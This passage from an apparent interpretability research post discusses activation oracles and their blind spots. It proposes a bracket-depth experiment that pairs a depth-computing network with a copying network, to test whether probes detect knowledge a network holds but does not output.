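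Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, can also miss information in those activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle fails to report a count, the activation may still represent it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes reducing invented answers by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This should remove random guesses, but not a wrong answer that the oracle gives consistently.

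The closest existing test to counting may be a task in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), where the oracle has to name the numbers in an equation from a model's activations. Those numbers appear in the text, whereas a model has to work out the length of a list. The benchmark also checks for answers that are obviously invented, given the text behind the activation. A counting version would need a stricter check, because an answer of 9 for a list of ten is wrong but not obviously invented.

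### A possible test using depth

The following design is a proposal based on these requirements, not a published experiment. It uses two trained networks that behave identically during the test, although only one ever needs to compute depth.

Each input consists of a printed number, an unfinished string of round brackets and a marker, either `?` or `!`. The depth network learns to output the current depth after `?` and the printed number after `!`. The copying network learns to output the printed number after both. If the depth is 4, the test with `!` produces all four kinds of case:

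| Network | Printed number | Output after `!` | Has the depth? | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth network | 4 | 4 | Yes | Ordinary success |
| Depth network | 7 | 7 | Yes | Hidden knowledge |
| Copying network | 4 | 4 | No | Lucky guess |
| Copying network | 7 | 7 | No | Ordinary mistake |

The detection method may use only the runs with `!`, where the two networks always give the same output. Researchers reserve the runs with `?` for checking the method's verdicts. A method that needed `?` would be little help in finding hidden knowledge, because anyone who could use `?` could ask for the depth directly.

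The depth network might compute the depth only when the marker is `?`, and so not have it after `!`. To prevent this, researchers can restrict the marker's attention to the printed number and the last bracket. The network must then gather the information about depth at the last bracket, before the marker. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the state at that bracket is the same whichever marker follows.

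Researchers can confirm this by copying the last bracket's state from a string of depth 7 into one of depth 4. After `?`, the depth network should output 7, and the copying network's output should stay the same.

A probe might read depth from the copying network too, as it might from an untrained one. If it does equally well on both networks, it fails the test, however accurate it is. People who count any readable information as knowledge would reject this scoring, because it assumes that a network has an answer only if the network can act on it.

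The brackets should fill the same number of positions in every string, so that length can't reveal the depth. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its counting analyses, where each item adds two tokens to the model's written reasoning.

To test the networks on new inputs, researchers could train them on depths up to 10 and printed numbers up to 15, then give them strings with depths of 11 to 15. The depth network will probably make some mistakes after `?`. If it outputs 11 for a string of depth 12, a probe that reads 12 is correct but may have computed the depth itself, while a probe that reads 11 is more likely to have found the network's own estimate. But if the network outputs 10 for every deeper string, the fault may lie in its output step, and researchers should leave those strings out of the score.

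Finally, the test needs several pairs of networks trained from different starting points. A thousand strings from one pair still give only one comparison between a network that has the depth and one that lacks it. With five pairs, guessing at random would pick the network that has the depth in every pair only 3% of the time.
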